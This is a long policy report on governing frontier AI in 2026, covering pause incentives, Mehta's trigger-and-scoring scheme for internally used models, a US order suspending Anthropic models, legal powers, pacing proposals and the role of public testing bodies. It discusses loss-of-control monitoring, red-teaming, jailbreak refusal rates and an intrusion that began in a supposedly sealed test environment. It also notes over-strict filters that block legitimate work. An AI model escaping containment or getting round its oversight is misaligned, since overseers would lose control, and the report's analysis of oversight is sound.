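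Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting on a promise to its rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pause commitment in its scaling policy with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

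### Why is it hard to pause alone?

Suppose two developers have equally good new models, and each can release now or spend three months on safeguards first. They split a $10 billion market equally if they release at the same time. Otherwise, the first to release gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each early release costs each developer $2 billion on average through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust.

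| Profit in $ billion | B pauses | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 6 |
| A releases now | A: 6, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to release an AI system now or wait. Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by releasing now. B faces the same choice, so both release and earn $1 billion each, when they could have earned $5 billion each by waiting. A promise to wait doesn't solve the problem, because each company would still gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than $1 billion would solve it if every violation were punished. If the authorities caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. A public release is easy to see, but a company could secretly continue training, so a joint pause in training needs better inspection than a joint delay in release.

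The table exaggerates the problem for short pauses. A two-week pause rarely costs a company $3 billion in sales, and customers and staff may reward caution. The table is more accurate for long pauses. Tech Trenches quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

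### Five ways to slow or stop several firms

| Method | Who could order it | Evidence needed | How others could check | How it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer, or a regulator with power over releases | Tests that show a dangerous skill | Lists of approved users and access logs | Defenders have repaired the main flaws |
| Triggers agreed in advance | A public coordinator | A score or test result beyond a published limit | Audits of the score and the safeguards | The model passes a new assessment |
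| Emergency order | A government | Signs of serious and urgent danger | Outsiders try to use the model | The order expires unless someone renews it |
| Recall | A regulator with power over products already released | A serious fault in a released model | Easy for hosted models, very hard for downloaded copies | The developer supplies a safe version or withdraws the model for good |
| Coordinated pacing | A legislature, or companies by agreement | Progress that is outrunning safety work | Evaluators inside each company, and computing records | A fixed date, or a finding that safety has caught up |

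Companies already use staged release, and one government has issued an emergency order. The other three measures are mainly proposals or legal powers that haven't been used.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking ability, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology and security companies access so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

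OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking skills, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version has stricter limits. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% of attempts that Astra didn't refuse would still face further filters. OpenAI warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defenders' work.

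Early access helps only if repairs reach users in time. When OpenAI tested its defences in September, it found that attackers could exploit an error in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they had not released a new version, so finding the flaw faster would have made little difference to companies waiting for the repair.

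The developer also chooses who counts as a defender. Large software companies are an obvious choice because their repairs protect many customers, but a hospital or small utility may have no way to prepare. A public body could set the rules for choosing defenders and require developers to warn the organisations most at risk. It would have to act quickly, because a rival or open-weight model may have the same capabilities within months.

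### Mehta's two layers

Mehta sets out a detailed system of triggers for models that companies use internally. Its first layer sends warnings to people who can act on them, and the second determines how much protection each model needs.

In the first layer, company staff, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures to a public coordinator. In the American version, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess them. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of experts on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, such as cutting a model's network access. If the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more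 companies within a set period, the coordinator would treat it as a possible danger to the whole sector.

The second layer uses three measures:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It equals C × A × R, where C is the computing used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector.
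- **Cumulative red-team hours** measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours are multiplied by one weight for independence and another for access, so an hour by the developer's own staff counts for less than an hour by an equally well-informed outsider.
- **The alignment robustness score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and in unfamiliar conditions.

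A model with high compute-at-risk, few red-team hours or a low robustness score would need stronger controls, such as tighter network isolation, an independent audit or a ban on adding users. The coordinator would also track how fast compute-at-risk was growing across the largest developers, and their results on tests of dangerous capabilities and of agents. If progress sped up, the coordinator could tighten the requirements for all these developers, as financial authorities raise capital buffers in a credit boom. It would have to explain its decision publicly but would not have to act automatically on these measures.

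### One model under Mehta's rules

Suppose a company uses a new model as a research agent. Training took 4 × 10^26 calculations. The coordinator's best estimates are 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, which gives a compute-at-risk of 4 × 10^25. This is below Mehta's illustrative top tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25.

But the company has said little about the agent's tools, so autonomy could be as high as 0.7 and reach as high as 0.3. Mehta would use these upper estimates, which raise the score to 8.4 × 10^25 and put the model in the top tier. If the company disclosed enough to lower the upper estimates to 0.55 and 0.22, the score would fall to 4.84 × 10^25 and the model would leave that tier.

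A top-tier model needs 1,000 weighted red-team hours. Using the weights from Mehta's own example, this one falls short:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 2,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 600 |
| An outside contractor | 500 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 245 |
| A government institute | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Total | 2,600 | | | 885 |

The company could make up the difference by adding 384 hours from its own team or by giving the government institute full access for another 115 hours.

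The model must also reach a robustness score of 0.75. Suppose it stays within its permissions in 90% of short tests but only 50% of long tasks. If the two count equally, it scores 0.70 and fails. The coordinator would then stop the agent from changing the company's production software, bar new users and tools, and order an independent evaluation. The company could continue other research.

But if short tests counted for 70% of the score, the same model would get 0.78 and pass. Mehta doesn't fix these weights and calls the thresholds illustrative. Nobody has shown that any of the three measures predicts incidents, or that a model with 1,000 weighted hours is safer than one with 885. Mehta proposes to test this with a trial at one company and with exercises that simulate thefts, sabotage and sudden advances.

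Another weakness in the definition of autonomy is that it is relative to the most autonomous system in the sector, so every company's agents could become twice as autonomous without changing any score. The coordinator's other tests might reveal the change, but compute-at-risk alone would miss the kind of joint build-up that the system is supposed to detect. A sealed test environment would bring a model's reach close to zero, but the Hugging Face intrusion began in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. Mehta therefore adds a minimum reach value for highly capable models.

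Mehta concedes that the scores could give false assurance. A central bank can lend to banks if their buffers fail, but AI has no equivalent. Making the thresholds binding before the trials would be a mistake, but the coordinator could use the red-team weights sooner, since they make it easy to see how much of a company's testing was independent.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order shows that a government can remove a hosted model from use within a day, but also that the existing powers are badly suited to the purpose.

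The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters for sales of chips to China, but none was as broad as this order, which covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States.

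Anthropic said that the government was worried that people could bypass its models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and shared by other companies' models. If other models did share them, an order against one company left much of the danger in place. Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Without published evidence, outsiders could not tell whether this suspicion was right.

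The order began and ended privately. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter dated 30 June that it no longer needed a licence. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

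Mehta treats abuse by the state as a danger in its own right. The proposed remedies include limits on how officials may use the information they collect, court review, and the expiry of the powers unless the legislature renews them. These remedies would slow an emergency order only slightly if the court reviewed it after it took effect.

### What does the law allow?

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to slow or stop deployment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk that the Act classes as systemic. Where necessary, it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. It can fine developers that refuse to comply.

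The Commission would normally gather evidence and talk to the developer first, so this power suits a persistent danger better than one that worsens within hours. It also covers only the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. The Act's exemption for research before release would still apply.

The United States has no general law that lets a federal agency stop the training or release of a dangerous model. Export controls cover some cases, and the Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices. The state laws in California and New York rely mainly on fines, though California's governor has published recommendations for an emergency shutdown power. The White House Accord adds no power to stop training or release. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes it as a 308-word document with no deadlines, named auditors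 or consequences for companies that ignore it.

After a recall, a regulator can check that a hosted model is off by sending it a request. No law can fully recall an open-weight model, however. A regulator could order websites to remove the file and large companies to stop using it, but private copies would remain, so any effective control of a dangerous open-weight model has to come before its release.

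### Calls for a shared speed limit

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the field, which would stop companies from racing one another. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed the same day, but the companies kept launching products.

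The appeals became more specific on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei now wants in law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, and general pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety research.

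The wait would limit how often a new model could help build a newer one. Even if training became almost instant, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day rule. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Development could continue during the wait, because people and older models could still do the work.

An evaluator inside the company could check whether researchers were using the new model. The exemption would still cause disputes, because some work, such as a tool that finds errors in training code, may help both safety and capability. The evaluator's independence also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to please Anthropic.

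On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different trigger, shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This would tie the pause to the danger more closely than a number of days does, but it requires a measure of intelligence that companies and governments would accept.

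Some critics think these proposals are too weak. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. The disagreement is largely about how long alignment research needs, because a national speed limit could provide a few extra months, but no country has a long enough lead to provide ten years.

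### Foreign rivals and competition law

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. The objection that delay gives up this lead is strong against long pauses by one country, and the US–China channel for reporting incidents does nothing to coordinate pauses. The objection is weaker against a short delay that a company uses to work on security, as Anthropic says it is doing, because a rival that steals the model gains the whole lead at once.

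Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google over their leaders' statements supporting pacing. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to an agreement that would give subscribers a worse product for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

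American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the government's 2014 statement on sharing cyber-threat information doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A law that imposed the same waiting period on all of them would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because they wouldn't need to agree on anything.

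That law could still protect large companies from smaller ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and says its fixed costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. A rule that covered only frontier models would address much of this objection, but it would also exclude small models with a dangerous capability.

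### False alarms and services that people depend on

Suppose developers release 100 models a year and two are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would stop about 12 models a year, about ten of them safe. If a second, independent and equally accurate test had to confirm the first, only two or three models would be stopped each year, about one of them safe. But requiring both tests would miss about one dangerous model in five, instead of one in ten. A sensible rule might allow a halt of a few days after one failed test and require a second failure for anything longer.

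Fear of false alarms can also do harm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Stopping a model that people already use is harder than delaying a new one. If a hospital's appointment system relies on the model, an immediate shutdown could hurt patients whom the original danger didn't affect. An authority could reduce this harm by first switching off the dangerous function, such as an agent's ability to act on other systems, and by letting essential services return to an earlier version. Hospitals would need to have tested that version beforehand. Without such preparation, officials might hesitate to stop a widely used model even if they had strong evidence against it.

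## Where does each kind of safeguard do better, and at what cost?

A company can usually fix its own model faster than an outside body could, and it knows more about the fault. An outside body can compare many companies and has less reason to downplay a problem.

| | Firm-level safeguards | System-wide safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster, because the people who find a fault can often change a filter or permission the same day | Slower, because the body must first gather evidence and hear from the companies involved |
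| Technical detail | Better, because staff can read the logs and rerun the task | Limited to what companies hand over or a law lets the body demand |
| Reach across firms | One company's models and customers | Better, because every company that takes part can learn from the others |
| Independence | Weak, because safety staff work for managers who want to sell the product | Better, if the body has its own money and can publish freely |
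| Enforceability | Strong while managers support a rule, but they can also waive it | Better if a law sets penalties, and weak if the scheme is voluntary |
| Cost | Each company pays for its own work, and many repeat the same work | One body can do the work for everyone, but companies must supply it with information |
| When it fails | Usually harms one company's customers and the outsiders its agents reach | Can mislead every company at once, along with a public that trusted the result |

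In the first two rows, the company does better only after it has noticed the fault. The comparison in the last row depends on how many others rely on the company. If 200 deployers use one model, a failure of its developer's safeguards can do as much damage as a mistake by a public body.

### Should developers have the main responsibility?

Developers hold the logs, training records and earlier versions of a model, so their staff can find which change caused a failure and correct it within hours. They also know what each product is for. A coding agent has to run programs that would be alarming in a customer-service chatbot, so a single rule would suit neither. Developers can also pay for scarce experts. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told Congress in July 2026 that the government finds it hard to recruit people to test models because they could easily earn more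 elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

These are good reasons for developers to make the repairs, but weaker reasons for them to decide how much safety is enough. A safety team that wants to delay a release must persuade managers who would lose sales. The team also sees only its own company's customers, and the company controls the first account of any incident. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said no company can deal with dangers such as new biological threats alone.

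### What did experts expect to work?

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* is the largest survey on this question. In August 2024, it invited 303 specialists to rate 27 safety measures, and 76 completed the survey. They worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each measure, they said whether they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. They also chose the ten measures they would combine.

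The study singled out eight measures. The percentages show the share of experts who agreed, from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | Needs an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Yes |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | No |
| Outside audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% | Yes |
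| Outside assessment of the company's tests | 63–83% | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Partly |
| Risk committees and internal auditors | 59–79% | No |
| Limits, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Yes |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | No |

The ratings don't clearly favour either level. Experts rated risk assessments, which a company can do alone, about as highly as outside audits. But in their comments, several doubted companies' assessments of themselves, because a company has a reason to want the release to go ahead. Almost two-thirds of the experts put outside audits among their ten choices.

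The experts surveyed had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. This probably makes measures that need an outsider look better than they are, since a competent outsider may not exist. The ratings also don't account for cost. Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, and another 29 people began the long questionnaire but didn't finish it.

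The survey is also old for this field. Its respondents were thinking of models such as GPT-4o, and none of the 27 measures deals specifically with supervising agents during training and testing, where most of the 2026 incidents began. Those incidents could have raised or lowered the ratings, since they showed how much a developer can miss, but developers also found most of the known cases themselves.

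### Preparing for failures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policy should focus on limiting damage. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts with how hard it is to estimate the danger. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe, so experts' estimates differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, because reasonable people can reject them.

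They also argue that restrictions can increase the danger. If the law lets only a few companies build powerful models, more products will depend on each model, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on restrictions would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model.

Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before a failure so that it does less harm. They would usually leave control with the people closest to the use of AI, such as deployers and users, and they sort the useful policies into four groups:

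- Governments can protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.
- They can hire technical experts, fund research on risks and require transparency from developers.
- They can set up early warning systems, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers.
- They can promote competition, including through open-weight models, and divide oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups to help however AI develops, but concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their argument therefore supports several system-wide safeguards, including compulsory incident reports, but counts against licences to build models, bans on open-weight models and reliance on a single regulator.

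Events in October 2026 support part of the argument. AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world took sites offline to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AI developers could not repair other people's websites, so each site's protection depended on whoever ran it. Britain's budget that month also put £165 million into defences against biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Much of that spending could be useful even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon.

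The incidents of 2026 fit the essay less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and most of the incidents began in training or tests. They could fairly reply that ordinary security still limited the harm, since Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it. That is less reassuring for a new disease, which would spread while doctors were still developing a vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that existing controls on dangerous materials work whether or not a terrorist uses AI, but they also accept that governments may have spent far too little on preventing pandemics. Restricting the most dangerous AI capabilities could at least give governments time to improve those defences.

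### Does safety work belong with the deployer?

The factory-gate argument, that a developer can't finish making a model safe before shipping it, also shifts attention to the organisations that use the model. A developer doesn't know that a clinic's patients are mostly elderly, or that the clinic has let its agent cancel appointments. Busy staff also tend to relax their checks over time, and a colleague is most likely to notice.

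Supporters therefore want deployers to employ people who understand AI safety and can stop a system. There is a precedent in banking, where the US Federal Reserve told banks in 2011 to test and challenge the statistical models they relied on, including those bought from suppliers. One version of the proposal would base staffing on the number of people affected. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need one part-time owner with the authority to halt it, while one that affects over a million would need separate teams to run it, check it and audit the checks.

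Even good safety staff at each deployer wouldn't see the whole market. Safety officers at 40 hospitals might each investigate the same fault without realising that they share it, and they couldn't retrain the model. But a reporting system would work much better with such staff in place, because someone has to recognise an incident before anyone can report it. Supporters of the factory-gate argument accept that some protection has to come earlier, since no deployer could reverse a mass-casualty attack.

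### What can the public testing bodies afford?

The American testing body, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Regular annual funding | Up to $10 million | £66 million, or nearly $90 million |
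| Additional money | A $10 million loan, spread over two years | £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Federal Budget IQ quotes the American funding figure from Congress's explanation of its 2026 spending law. The AI Security Institute gives the British funding and the number of technical staff. The staff ratio is a press figure from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, not an official count.

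Press reports differ on the funding gap between the American center and the British institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, mainly because it counts half of the loan, which raises the American total to $15 million. The comparison leaves out some related American work, since Congress also told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement.

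The gap will probably grow. Britain's 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, before the extra £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. A bill in the US Congress would give CAISSI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop.

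Even that is much less than developers can pay. If the reported price of its contract with Accenture is right, Anthropic will spend $200 million a year on evaluators for one company, 20 times the regular budget of the American centre that tests models from the whole industry.

A small budget can also make test results misleading. The British institute warned in July 2026 that tests run with little computing power may understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Besides testing fewer models, an underfunded tester might therefore wrongly conclude that some of them are safe.

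### Could a central body make things worse?

Companies may gain influence over the body that is supposed to check them, which economists call regulatory capture. A testing body needs access to the companies' models and often hires their former staff. Leaders of the British institute previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without such people, a testing body would struggle to design a serious test. Money may create a stronger dependence. According to TechRadar, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British biosecurity laboratory £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is investing. The laboratory might hesitate to criticise a company whose credits it needed.

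Politicians can also undermine a testing body. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISSI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might now soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. A legal right of access to models, a budget fixed for several years and a duty to publish would protect a testing body from both kinds of pressure. Without them, it could be worse than having no testing body, because people may trust an official verdict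 more than a company's own report.

Having several central testers is safer than having one. If everyone relies on the same tester, they all miss the weaknesses it misses, and a government can silence it with one decision. Britain's institute has provided some backup for the American centre, CAISSI. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered and none that CAISSI had.

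Companies may also take less care because someone else is checking, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 90 of every 100 serious faults, so ten get through. If an outside tester then catches 60% of those ten, only four get through. But if the developer relaxes and catches only 70, the outside tester misses 12 of the remaining 30, which is more than the ten that got through without outside testing. In this example, adding the outside tester makes things worse only if the developer catches fewer than 75.

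Banking provides some evidence of moral hazard. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, particularly where institutions were weak. Insurance pays for the losses, so it removes more of the incentive to be careful than testing does. A government can limit the problem by keeping developers liable for harm even if their models have passed an official test.

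Official tests can also give the public false confidence, because someone who hears that the government tests AI models could easily assume that it approves them. The British MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that the institute's work had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The institute has no power to block a model, so this is little evidence of how good its tests are.

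The burden on small deployers depends on what the central body asks of them. A shop can't prepare the kind of risk report a developer publishes, but it could answer five questions after a serious incident. A shared body can also save small companies work. If 900 companies use a faulty connector and each spends 20 hours looking for the cause, they spend 18,000 hours in total. If a shared body finds the cause in 300 hours and each company spends one hour on the repair, the total is 1,200 hours. Requiring every small deployer to employ its own AI safety specialist would cost far more, so such a requirement makes most sense for large organisations and high-stakes uses.

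### Where the two levels meet

The British institute's tests of Anthropic's models show how each level can depend on the other. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, and that it used this access to identify risks. The institute has no regulatory power, so it needed Anthropic's cooperation to run the tests, and only Anthropic could change the models afterwards. Anthropic in turn learned of weaknesses from people whose pay didn't depend on the release.

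The two levels can also conflict, for example over urgent repairs. Suppose the law requires an outside test of every change to a widely used model, and the test takes ten days. The developer then discovers a jailbreak that attackers are using successfully 200 times a day. It could block the jailbreak in three hours, but if it waits for the test, attackers will succeed about 2,000 more times. However, a hurried update can introduce a new fault for every customer at once, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

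The law could allow the developer to tighten a filter or remove a permission immediately, as long as it told the outside body the same day and kept the old version ready. The outside test would follow within ten days. But even a tighter filter can do harm. If it blocked questions about poisons, a hospital might discover this only when a doctor asked about an overdose.
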